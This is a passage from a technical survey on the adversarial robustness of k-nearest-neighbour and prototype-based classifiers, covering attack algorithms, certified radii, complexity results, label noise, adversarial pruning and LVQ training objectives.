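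Sitawarin and colleagues tested the attack with k = 3, 5 and 7 on seven datasets, with up to 15,000 points and 54 features. It found smaller average ℓ2 changes than three earlier attacks on all seven datasets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them for k = 7. The average improvement over the best earlier attack was 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. On the other three datasets for k = 7, its average change was larger than the best earlier attack's, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

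GeoAdEx's largest gains came where the classes overlap and small cells of both labels lie close together. On two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 20 dimensions, it found an average change of 0.043 for 7-NN, while the attack of Yang and colleagues found 0.220. Relying on the older attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness about fivefold.

For k = 3, GeoAdEx took 7 to 64 seconds per input, while the attack of Wang and colleagues took 1 to 4. The paper prints exactly the same times for k = 5 and k = 7, which looks like a copying error, so its figures don't show how running time grows with k. In a separate timing test, at least one of the older attacks did better than GeoAdEx on two of the three datasets when limited to about a second per input, but GeoAdEx benefited more from extra time.

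### Certifying a whole region at once

A verifier can also fix the size of the input change in advance and check which labels are possible. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024) do this in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*. Abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs, runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once by using a simple shape that contains the set. The paper uses either a box, which gives each feature an interval, or a zonotope, which can also record some relationships between features.

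The tool kNAVe returns a set that always includes every label an altered input could get, according to its software page, abstract-machine-learning's *Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors*. If the set contains only one label, no allowed change can alter the classification. If it contains several, the input may still be robust, because some of those labels may never occur. Each successful proof therefore gives a lower bound on the exact radius, and repeating the test with larger changes can raise that bound.

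A simple interval calculation on the line loses precision because it bounds each distance separately. If the input can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, the A points at −1 and 1 are at most 4 away, and the B point at 7 is at least 4 away. These bounds allow 7 to tie with both −1 and 1, which would let class B win, so the calculation stops certifying at 3, as the half-gap does. The exact radius is 3.5, because the input is 4 away from −1 only at 3 and 4 away from 1 only at −3, so both distances cannot reach 4 at once.

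Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, removed this imprecision. Their method is complete, meaning that it certifies every input that is robust to the chosen changes. It divides the space into hypercubes and builds a graph of which training points can come before which others in order of distance. They report much higher certification rates than earlier methods and say that theirs remains scalable. They describe earlier certification methods as incomplete, which is true of the ones people had run for k above 1, although the full versions of both cell searches were already exact in principle.

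| Method | Result for k above 1 | Data with k above 1 | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked bisectors, Wang and colleagues | lower bound | MNIST, two and ten digits | distances and rankings, independent of k |
| Greedy attack, Wang and colleagues | upper bound | MNIST, two digits | a few quadratic programs |
| All cells, Yang and colleagues | exact | none | up to about nᵏ programs |
| Up to 50 cells, Yang and colleagues | upper bound | nine two-class datasets | up to 50 programs |
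| Full outward search, Sitawarin and colleagues | exact, or both bounds if stopped early | none | up to about nᵏ cells |
| Restricted outward search, Sitawarin and colleagues | upper bound | seven datasets | 7 to 64 seconds for k = 3 |
| Abstract interpretation, Fassina and colleagues | proof for a chosen size, so a lower bound | several benchmark datasets | one run on a box or zonotope |
| Proximity graph, Ranzato and colleagues | exact answer for a chosen size | widely used benchmark datasets | a search through possible neighbour orders |

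### Can a better algorithm avoid the explosion?

Barceló and colleagues studied how the computing time must grow with k. They asked whether any input within a given distance of the original gets a different label, or equivalently, whether the exact radius is at most that distance. With Euclidean distance, going through all the cells takes time n^O(k), where the exponent of n grows in proportion to k. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but k = 3 on the MNIST training set still requires solving trillions of programs.

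A much better algorithm would keep the exponent of n constant and limit the rapid growth to a factor that depends only on k. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable, and they form the class FPT. With 60,000 points and k = 9, nᵏ is about 10⁴³, while 2ᵏ × n² is about 2 × 10¹².

W[1] is a larger class that plays roughly the same role for these problems as NP does for ordinary ones. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would yield one for every problem in W[1], including the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains m nodes that are all directly linked to one another. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the exact Euclidean radius is W[1]-hard in k, so no algorithm can keep the exponent constant unless FPT and W[1] are the same class.

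The proof turns a network into a training set and sets k = 2m − 1. The input is at the origin, and m training points of its own class are at or extremely near the origin. Each node becomes a training point of the other class, at distance α from the origin. Two of these node points are also α apart if their nodes are linked, and slightly farther apart if not. To change the label, the adversary has to move the input as close to m of the node points as it is to the points at or near the origin.

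When m = 3, and so k = 5, the points for three nodes that are all linked to one another form a regular tetrahedron with the origin. The adversary then only has to reach the tetrahedron's centre, about 0.612α from the origin. If any two of the nodes are not linked, the points are more spread out and the adversary has to move farther. Computing the exact radius therefore determines whether the network contains three nodes that are all linked. For general m, the corresponding distance is α√(m/(2(m + 1))).

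The differences in distance are tiny. For a network of 100 nodes with ten links each, the squared distances are 214 for linked pairs and 218 for the others, before a final rescaling. Real training sets may not involve such fine distinctions, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast on most of them.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that FPT and W[1] differ, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Until October 2026, a main reason to believe they differ was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables and would have implied that FPT ≠ W[1]. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis that month.

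The refutation removes this argument for the assumption but doesn't show that the two classes are equal. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation yields subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT and many related problems, including the search for a large set of nodes with no links between them. Swapping links and non-links turns that search into the clique problem. But the running time is subexponential in the size of the whole network. For a clique of five nodes among 60,000, such an algorithm could be far slower than trying every group of five, so it isn't an FPT algorithm.

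The old hypothesis also supported a stronger claim, which has lost that support. As Molter (2026) recalls in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, the hypothesis implied that one can't substantially improve on the n^O(m) time that it takes to try all groups of m nodes. Through the reduction above, the same limit applied to computing the exact k-NN radius. The assumption that FPT and W[1] differ rules out a constant exponent, but by itself it allows one that grows much more slowly than k, such as √k.

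Researchers still use the weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter's November 2026 paper collects results that once relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis but can rest on FPT ≠ W[1] instead, and proves seven more. Barceló and colleagues also proved that the Euclidean problem is NP-complete when k can grow with the data. That result depends on neither assumption, and it means that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle all k unless P = NP.

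### Votes under ℓ1

When both the classifier and the adversary use the ℓ1 norm, the robustness problem is already hard for 1-NN, by the reduction from knapsack in the last section. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete for every odd k, so fixing k doesn't help.

The construction for larger k starts from the k = 1 case, with one training point per class. It adds m − 1 points of each class near the input and uses an extra coordinate to push the two original points far away. The nearby points always vote, and their votes cancel out, so the closer of the two distant points decides the label. Voting therefore makes the problem no easier, because the label may still depend on which of two points is closer.

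The problem is also NP-complete when every feature is 0 or 1 and distance is the number of features that differ. But Barceló and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers could solve 1-NN problems with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes. In one example with black-and-white images of the digits 4 and 9, changing the classifier's label for a 4 to a 9 required flipping at least 13 of the image's 784 pixels.

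## Does more or cleaner data make nearest-neighbour rules robust?

All the radii so far are for a fixed set of stored points. For 1-NN, they depend on where the training points lie and whether their labels are correct, so theorists have asked what happens as the training set grows.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define a classifier's robustness radius in the same way as the exact radius, except that the classifier need not label the original input correctly. Their "astuteness" at radius r is the true robust accuracy, measured over the whole population the data come from instead of a test set. They give three possible reasons for low astuteness: the rule may stay fragile even with unlimited data, the training set may be too small, or a different training algorithm might have done better.

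### More data, more mislabelled neighbours

Suppose all inputs in some region belong to one class, but a random 10% of the training points there carry the wrong label. Under 1-NN, each mislabelled point has its own Voronoi cell, in which every input gets the wrong label. If 1,000 training points lie on a line of length 1, the mislabelled ones are about 0.01 apart on average. With 100,000 points, they are about 0.0001 apart. An adversary can change the prediction by moving an input into the nearest wrong cell, so the robustness radius shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

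Accuracy on unaltered inputs does not reveal the problem. If test labels have the same 10% error rate, the test label and the nearest training label agree when both are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%). 1-NN therefore scores 82% however small its radii become.

Letting a fixed number of neighbours vote doesn't help as the training set grows. With k = 3, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three labels are wrong, which has a probability of 2.8%. But among 1,000 separate groups of three near the input, about 28 will vote for the wrong class. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the radius tends to zero for every fixed k, wherever both labels are possible and their probabilities vary continuously. They place many small, disjoint balls close to the input. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training points, and almost surely the k nearest neighbours of one ball's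 centre all have the first label while those of another's all have the second, so one of these two centres gets a different label from the input.

The theorem describes a limit that real datasets may be too small to approach. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest mislabelled point shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. This factor is 2 in one dimension and about 1,000 in ten.

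Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that fitting noisy labels exactly, as 1-NN does, makes a classifier vulnerable for any data distribution. Uniformly random errors do nearly as much damage as the worst errors an adversary could choose at the same rate. Their evidence suggests that typical real-world label errors are less harmful than uniform ones, so the 10% example may overstate the harm.

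### How many neighbours have to vote?

The Bayes classifier gives each input its more probable label, and no classifier is more accurate. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is, provided k is at least of order √(dn log n) and remains a vanishing share of the n training points, where d is the dimension of the data. With k this large, the mix of labels is close to the true probabilities simultaneously in every ball containing k training points. Robustness requires the majority vote to be right everywhere near an input, because the adversary can choose where to move it, whereas good accuracy requires only that most votes be right.

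For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, √(dn log n) is about 22,700, even ignoring the theorem's constants. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the votes would have to come from other digits. Reducing k to 1% of the training set would take about 150 million images. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call this k too high to use and leave open whether it is necessary.

A later result suggests that it isn't. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, show that k only has to grow faster than log n (about 11 for MNIST) while shrinking as a share of n. There are about n/k separate groups of neighbours, and the chance that a given group votes wrongly falls exponentially with k, so if k outgrows log n, all the votes are eventually right. They also show that slower growth fails for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 where the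 probability of the first label equals the input.

Their slightly different aim is for an input's label to hold at every point closer to the input than to any place where the other class is at least as probable. This protects the input for half the distance towards the nearest such place, whereas the 2018 theorem guarantees the Bayes classifier's full radius. The newer theorem therefore doesn't formally settle the older question. It also concerns a limit, so it doesn't determine which k to use with 60,000 images.

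### Removing training points with doubtful labels

Since large k is impractical, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed a 1-NN rule that first cleans its training set:

1. For each training point, take a vote among its nearest neighbours. If the vote is too close, the point gets no confident label.
2. Mark the point as trusted if its own label matches the confident label and all training points within distance r have that confident label too.
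3. Keep all trusted points, and as many others as possible, so that any two kept points with different labels are more than r apart.

Only the cleaning step uses a vote among many neighbours. With the experimental settings and 2,000 training points, about 157 neighbours vote on each point, and more than 95% of them must agree.

They state that in densely sampled regions where the Bayes classifier is robust, the cleaned rule has a radius close to r. But the algorithm as printed guarantees only about r/2, because it can keep two points with different labels barely more than r apart, and 1-NN changes its label midway between them.

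The method did better than both ordinary 1-NN and 1-NN trained on added adversarial examples at every attack size on two datasets, a two-dimensional set of interlocking half-moons and a set of seven abalone measurements. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 training images of each, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones. The attacks, which included the straight-line move, were fairly weak, so the true accuracy under attack could be lower.

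### Separated classes and dense samples

With clean labels, 1-NN can be robust without any of this. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) assumes that each class lies on its own surface (a manifold) in the input space, and that the surfaces don't touch. The surfaces may have far fewer dimensions than the space. For example, rotating and shifting an image of a single digit produces a three-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

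The points equally far from the two closest classes form an ideal boundary. Let R be the shortest distance from the data surfaces to this boundary, which is half the gap between the closest two classes under Euclidean distance. Suppose also that every point on a surface has a training point of its class within distance δ. Then 1-NN correctly labels everything within ε of the surfaces if

δ ≤ 2(R − ε).

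The proof again uses the triangle inequality. An altered input lies within ε of its own surface, so a training point of the right class is at most ε + δ away. The other surfaces are at least 2R from its own, so every wrong-class training point is at least 2R − ε away. The condition makes the first number no larger than the second. (At exact equality the two classes could tie, so a strict guarantee needs δ slightly smaller.)

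If the classes are 2 units apart, R is 1. To tolerate changes of size ε = 0.5, the classifier needs a training point within 1 unit of every point on the surface. For ε = 0.9, it needs one within 0.2 units, and this distance shrinks to zero as ε approaches R.

The number of training points needed grows like 1/δˢ, where s is the dimension of the surfaces, not the number of pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two parallel squares with sides of 20 units, for which a grid of 450 points gives δ = 1 and a grid of 1,682 points gives δ = 0.5. The same grid on ten-dimensional cubes would need about 10¹⁵ points per class for δ = 1. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For flat, parallel surfaces 2 units apart, δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) is enough, which at ε = 0.9 allows δ = 0.63 instead of 0.2.

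They also compared 1-NN with an idealized form of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns the right label only inside a ball around each training point. On the flat surfaces, this classifier needs more training points than 1-NN by a factor that grows at least like 2^(s/2). When samples are dense, Voronoi cells stretch far out from the surface, so 1-NN extends each label into space that the balls don't cover. The comparison assumes that the adversarially trained classifier is wrong everywhere outside its balls, but a real neural network may label some of those points correctly.

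This theorem is compatible with the one about fixed k because they make opposite assumptions about the labels. The fixed-k theorem shows fragility where both labels are possible at the same place. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, who describe their result as complementary, assume that each place on a surface has only one possible label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also prove that k-NN is robust well inside regions where the label is certain. A single mislabelled training point breaks the proof for separated surfaces, because a wrong-class point would then lie on the input's own surface.

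Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) prove in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* that if differently labelled inputs are always more than 2r apart, the robust accuracy of 1-NN at any radius below r tends to 100% as the training set grows. Not every accurate classifier has this property. A histogram classifier divides space into boxes and takes a vote in each, with a default label for empty boxes. If one class occupies the line from 0 to 0.25 and the other from 0.5 to 1, the box between them stays empty however much data is added, and it may get the second label. Inputs just below 0.25 then have tiny robustness radii even though the classes are well separated, whereas 1-NN, given enough data, places the boundary near the middle of the gap.

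### Deleting the fewest points that separate the classes

When the classes aren't separated, Yang and colleagues delete training points until they are, a method they call adversarial pruning. They remove the fewest points needed to leave any two points with different labels at least 2r apart, then run 1-NN or another classifier on the rest. The distance is 2r because each point needs a ball of radius r in which its label holds, and balls of different classes must not overlap.

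On a finite training set, the half-gap certificate gives each point that remains after pruning a certified radius of at least r. A test input at distance t from the nearest remaining point of its class has a certified radius of at least r − t. Pruning therefore guarantees nothing for an input more than r from every remaining point of its class, although the input's actual radius may still be large.

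We can choose the deletions by linking every two differently labelled points that are too close, then finding the fewest points whose removal leaves no links. This is the minimum vertex cover problem. In the six-point picture from the first section, the stray triangle at (1, 2) is 1 unit from one circle and about 2.24 from the other two. With r = 1, the triangle is linked only to the nearest circle, and deleting either point removes the link. With r = 1.2, the triangle is linked to all three circles, so the smallest solution is to delete the triangle. 1-NN then labels the input at (1, 1.5) a circle, with a certified radius of 1.46.

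With two classes, every link joins one class to the other, so the minimum number of deletions equals the largest number of links that share no endpoints. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds these links in time proportional to m√n for m links and n points. With three classes this equality can fail. For example, three mutually close points with different labels require two deletions, but any two of their links share an endpoint. Finding the minimum number of deletions is NP-hard for three or more classes. A greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary and still leaves the classes fully separated, so the guarantee for the remaining points holds.

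The 2018 cleaning method is designed to be robust where the Bayes classifier is robust, but the Bayes classifier can be a poor target. If the more probable label alternates over distances shorter than r, the Bayes classifier is robust nowhere, while a classifier that always gives the same label is robust everywhere and correct about half the time. Yang and colleagues therefore aim for the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) prove that pruning followed by 1-NN approaches this optimum as the training set grows, at any radius slightly below r, for every two-class distribution. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri chose not to keep the largest separated subset because it can be unstable even with a lot of data. This instability is compatible with the 2020 result because several quite different subsets can be equally robust.

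Yang and colleagues tested pruning on the same nine datasets they used for their attack. For 1-NN, they computed exact ℓ∞ radii and averaged them over 100 correctly classified test inputs. The table shows results for six of the datasets at the main setting of 0.3.

| Dataset | Training points kept | Accuracy before and after | Average exact radius before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
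| Forest cover | 1,417 of 2,000 | 72.5%, 68.5% | 0.066, 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |
| Half-moons | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0%, 84.0% | 0.058, 0.161 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5%, 96.5% | 0.070, 0.097 |

The setting of 0.3 appears to be the full distance between the classes, not half of it. Yang and colleagues also tried 0.5. If that were half the distance, the classes would have to be 1 apart, the largest distance possible between scaled inputs, and pruning would have deleted almost all of one class. But on several datasets, many points of both classes remained.

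On all nine datasets, the average radius grew by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69, while accuracy fell on seven. The 2018 method did equally well on four datasets and worse on the other five. Adding adversarial examples to the training set made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine.

The largest gain, on the diabetes data, is weak evidence for pruning, because the pruned classifier was 66.0% accurate, the same as a classifier in the same experiments that gave every input the same label. A constant classifier has an infinite radius, so pruning can raise the average radius by deleting most of a class. The 39% gain on MNIST, where accuracy fell by one percentage point, is better evidence that pruning can help. An alternative that deletes no data is to learn where to put the prototypes.

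### The cost that unlimited data cannot remove

The results so far show what happens in the limit but not how fast. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) noted that the work on nearest neighbours had not established the best possible rates. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, have now done so for two classes that meet at a boundary. They measure how much the error rate under attack exceeds the Bayes classifier's error rate without an attack. For the best possible method on the worst distribution they allow, this excess is of order

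n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

β measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary, and α how rarely they are close to one half. This version assumes equal smoothness in all directions and αβ < 1. The first term shrinks with more data, but the second doesn't depend on the sample size n. With β = 1, α = ½ and ten dimensions, halving the first term takes 256 times as much data. The second term is then r^(3/4), so reducing the attack size r to one-sixteenth only reduces that term to one-eighth.

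Their method reaches this rate by fitting a polynomial to the labels in each cell of a grid, rather than by using a nearest-neighbour rule. The cells must be at least of order r^(1/(β+1)) wide. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, that is about 0.1, ten times the size of the attack. Wide cells help for a reason similar to that for large k, because averaging over a wider area removes small islands of the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues also cite *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), which shows that fitting the training data exactly can be suboptimal under small attacks when the task is to predict a number.

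### Confining the adversary to a Voronoi cell

Part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from using the same radius for every input. If two training points with different labels are 1 unit apart, no classifier can be right throughout a ball of radius 1 around each. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) therefore restricts the adversary to moving a data point within the part of its ε-ball that lies inside its own Voronoi cell. The cells don't overlap, so a classifier can be right throughout all of these regions.

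When ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the balls already fit inside the cells, so restricting them to the cells has no effect. As ε grows without limit, each region expands to the whole cell. Kim and colleagues prove that 1-NN is then the most robust classifier on the training data, and that it is unique except for how it labels points on the cell walls. The proof is short because 1-NN gives every point in a cell the label of that cell's data point, as the measure requires.

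That is also the main objection, since the definition itself makes 1-NN the most robust classifier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure scores agreement with 1-NN and ignores generalization to new data. In the six-point picture, a classifier would need to predict "triangle" throughout the stray triangle's cell to get a perfect score, even if that label is a mistake. 1-NN gets a perfect score on such data, while its radius at a typical new input shrinks towards zero as mislabelled points accumulate. The result also depends on the chosen distance, because a different distance produces different cells and so a different "most robust" classifier.

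Voronoi cells may still be useful in training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already used them to limit the adversarial examples on which they trained neural networks. On MNIST, their network was 76.3% accurate under two gradient-based attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network given standard adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3. Neither figure is certified. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches tied on average over the range of attack sizes.

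The protected region can also vary without depending on individual training labels. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a classifier to keep its label constant around an input only as far as a suitable version of the Bayes classifier does. The regions of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) likewise depend on the true label probabilities, so a mislabelled training point doesn't get a region of its own. But nobody knows those probabilities for real images, so neither definition can be checked exactly on a benchmark.

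## How are prototypes and distances trained for large radii?

Adversarial pruning enlarges radii by deleting training points. LVQ instead keeps all the data and moves the prototypes, and some methods also learn the distance. This training requires a differentiable quantity that tends to grow with the radius, and some choices work much better than others.

### Three objectives for one input

Suppose a training input lies 2 units from the closest right-class prototype and 3 units from the closest wrong-class one, and the two prototypes are 2.5 units apart. The half-gap is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The bisector between the prototypes is (9 − 4)/(2 × 2.5) = 1 unit from the input, which is the exact radius if there are no other prototypes.

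GLVQ minimizes the average over all training inputs of

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻).

This ratio lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the label is right. For our input it is −1/5 = −0.2.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried a clipped triplet loss, which has a target radius ε:

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε).

The loss is zero once the half-gap reaches ε. With ε = 0.8, our input has a loss of 2 − 3 + 1.6 = 0.6.

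For their PNPC, Voráček and Hein maximize the average of

min(r, R),

where r is the pairwise certified radius and R is a cap. With R = 0.8, our input scores 0.8, because its radius of 1 exceeds the cap.

| Objective | Original input | Distances swapped, so misclassified | Prototypes 25 apart, same bisector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ loss (lower is better) | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Clipped triplet loss, ε = 0.8 (lower is better) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
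| PNPC objective, R = 0.8 (higher is better) | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |

The exact radius of a misclassified input is zero by definition, and it usually stays zero when the prototypes move slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. All three objectives avoid this. Voráček and Hein use a signed radius, which for a misclassified input is minus its distance to the bisector. In the second column, the input is 1 unit on the wrong side, so its signed radius is −1, and moving the bisector towards the input increases it.

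### Why GLVQ divides by the sum

Saralajew and colleagues explain that GLVQ normalizes the difference because training on a plain triplet loss can be unstable. The last column of the table shows one way this can happen. Both prototypes have moved directly away from their bisector until they are 25 units apart. The bisector hasn't moved, so every input keeps its label and exact radius, and the classifier is no more robust than before. But the half-gap has risen from 0.5 to 0.99, because the prototypes now lie in almost opposite directions from the input, and the clipped loss has dropped to zero.

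The GLVQ loss gets worse when the prototypes drift apart like this, because the sum of the distances grows faster than their difference. The PNPC objective stays the same, since it depends only on the bisector.

Dividing by the sum also makes GLVQ's pull stronger than its push. At d⁺ = 2 and d⁻ = 3, the loss changes by 0.24 per unit of d⁺ and 0.16 per unit of d⁻, whereas both rates are 1 for the plain difference.

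The drawback is that the GLVQ loss no longer measures a radius. An input at distances of 2 and 3 has a half-gap of 0.5 and a loss of −0.2. At distances of 4 and 6, the half-gap doubles to 1 but the loss stays the same. At distances of 20 and 21, the half-gap is 0.5 but the loss is only −0.02.

### The cap and the area under the robustness curve

Without a cap, training could give a few inputs huge radii at the expense of the rest. Suppose one set of prototypes gives two inputs radii of 5 and 0.1, and another set gives both a radius of 1. The plain averages are 2.55 and 1, which favour the first set. With R = 1.5 they become 0.8 and 1, which favour the second. Voráček and Hein note that capping is equivalent to using a hinge loss, a standard loss that penalizes only shortfalls from a target. This follows from

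min(r, R) = R − max(0, R − r).

The average capped radius also equals the area, between 0 and R, under the robustness curve, which plots certified robust accuracy against the radius. If three inputs have radii of 0.4, 1 and 3, the curve is at 100% up to 0.4, at 67% from there to 1, and at 33% from there to 3. The area under it between 0 and R = 1.5 is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.17 = 0.97, which is also the average of the capped radii 0.4, 1 and 1.5. Maximizing the PNPC objective therefore maximizes certified robust accuracy averaged over all radii up to R. This holds exactly only while every training input is classified correctly, because an error has a negative signed radius but counts as zero in the curve.

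Voráček and Hein point out that GLVQ's rescaling loses this interpretation. The clipped triplet loss keeps it, but for a weaker certificate, the half-gap m. The loss equals 2(ε − min(m, ε)), so minimizing it maximizes the area under the half-gap's robustness curve up to ε. The two objectives thus differ mainly in which certificate they use. The difference is large for Euclidean distance, where the pairwise bound can be several times the half-gap.

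### What the training experiments found

Saralajew and colleagues compared the GLVQ loss with clipped losses on MNIST with ℓ∞ distance, using targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the clipped losses. The GLVQ loss often gave the best guarantees at almost every radius, even though it has no target and, unlike the clipped loss, doesn't directly optimize the half-gap certificate. The researchers don't explain why. One possible reason is that a training input stops affecting the clipped loss once its margin reaches the target, while test inputs tend to have smaller margins than training inputs and would benefit from training margins above the target.

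Voráček and Hein's PNPC certified more MNIST images than GLVQ at ℓ∞ radius 0.4, but fewer at 0.1 and 0.3. For ℓ∞ classifiers, the pairwise bound is hardly larger than the half-gap, so these differences probably come from the loss function and other training choices rather than the bound.

Because the half-gap takes only one subtraction per input, Saralajew and colleagues could log the certified error throughout training. On the MNIST test set, the certified error at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 kept falling after the clean error had levelled off, so stopping at that point, as people often do, would have lost some robustness. The pairwise bound is also fast enough to recompute at every training step, and Voráček and Hein report training times of a few hours on a laptop.

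The number of prototypes also affects accuracy and robustness. In their 2019 experiments, Saralajew and colleagues trained a GLVQ model with one prototype per digit that was 83% accurate on clean MNIST images and 49% accurate under the worst of several ℓ2 attacks of size up to 1.5. With 128 prototypes per digit, these accuracies rose to 95% and 68%. GTLVQ, whose prototypes are flat subspaces, matched them with only one subspace per digit and reached 97% and 77% with ten.

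### Why cross-entropy can leave the radius small

Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) gives every prototype some influence on the decision. A prototype at Euclidean distance d from the input gets a weight of exp(−d²), and the probability of a class is its prototypes' share of the total weight. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative log probability of the correct class. The final layer of a neural network is usually trained in much the same way.

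In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, RSLVQ had a clean error of 1.70%, compared with 3.66% for GLVQ. Under a gradient-based attack of ℓ∞ size 0.3, RSLVQ's error rose to 100% and GLVQ's to 16.39%. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 8/255 raised RSLVQ's error from 54.71% to 99.04% and GLVQ's from 59.35% to 79.54%.

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of probabilities and cross-entropy. The bisector formula shows how this could happen. With one prototype per class, the probability of the right class depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which is

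(d⁻)² − (d⁺)² = 2Dr,

where D is the distance between the prototypes and r is the input's distance to their bisector. For our input, D is 2.5 and r is 1, so the difference is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. With prototypes 25 units apart, an input gets the same probability when it is only 0.1 from the bisector. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving the prototypes apart instead of moving the boundary away from the data. And once the probability is close to 100%, there is almost no loss left to reduce.

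However, the comparison with GLVQ may not isolate the effect of the loss. Saralajew and colleagues list both models as trained with ℓ∞ distance, but their formula for RSLVQ is Euclidean. If they used the formula as written, the distance could explain much of RSLVQ's failure, because a Euclidean GLVQ model in the 2019 experiments was only 5% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3.

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) later made a cleaner comparison in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. They trained similar soft models with cross-entropy and with a loss based on a certificate. Each model has 20 learned points, called components, which don't belong to any one class. A component at distance d from the input has similarity exp(−d/σ) to it, where σ is a learned scale. The score of a class is an average of these similarities, weighted differently for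 each class.

The certificate again comes from the triangle inequality. A move of size s changes every distance by at most s, so it multiplies each similarity by a factor between exp(−s/σ) and exp(s/σ). The same limits apply to the class scores. If the right class has score p and its strongest rival has score q, the label is therefore safe for moves smaller than

(σ/2) × ln(p/q).

If the components have different scales, using the smallest σ gives a valid bound. With one component per class, the formula reduces to the half-gap. For example, distances of 2 and 3 with σ = 1 give scores of e⁻² and e⁻³, and half the logarithm of their ratio is 0.5. Unlike a probability, log(p/q) doesn't level off as p/q grows, so training can keep increasing it up to a chosen cap.

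The bound is weaker if the model squares the distances, as RSLVQ does. Moving the input by a given amount changes a large squared distance more than a small one, so the proof has to allow for the distance to the farthest component. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, averaged over five training runs, with attacks and certificates for ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.

| Model | Training loss | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
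|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, plain distance | cross-entropy | 72.3% | 54.3% | 25.5% |
| Soft, plain distance | certificate | 83.6% | 60.7% | 34.9% |
| Soft, squared distance | cross-entropy | 77.3% | 57.7% | 0.7% |
| Soft, squared distance | certificate | 85.8% | 58.3% | 12.1% |
| GLVQ, plain distance, two prototypes per digit | GLVQ | 79.5% | 58.8% | 32.4% |

Training on the certificate instead of cross-entropy raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points with either distance, and it also raised clean accuracy. With squared distances, the two losses gave almost the same accuracy under attack, so changing the loss mostly made the model easier to certify. Saralajew and colleagues say it is unclear why even the models trained with cross-entropy resist attacks well. One possible reason is that every component stayed within the range of valid pixel values, which limits how far apart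 the components can be.

These soft models have a small advantage over GLVQ, and it doesn't hold at larger radii. At a radius of 1.58, GLVQ has a certified accuracy of 14.7%, while the best soft model has 12.7%. Large models were also hard to train on the certificate, because many components ended up at the same point.

### Learning the distance as well

Training can also change how much each direction counts, by learning the matrix M of a Mahalanobis distance d_M. All prototypes share M, so the terms that are quadratic in the move δ cancel, as they do for Euclidean distance. The input z therefore reaches the bisector between a right-class prototype w_i and a wrong-class prototype w_j when

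δᵀM(w_j − w_i) ≥ (d_M²(z, w_j) − d_M²(z, w_i))/2.

The shortest such δ points in the direction of M(w_j − w_i), which gives the ℓ2 distance to the bisector:

(d_M²(z, w_j) − d_M²(z, w_i)) / (2‖M(w_j − w_i)‖₂).

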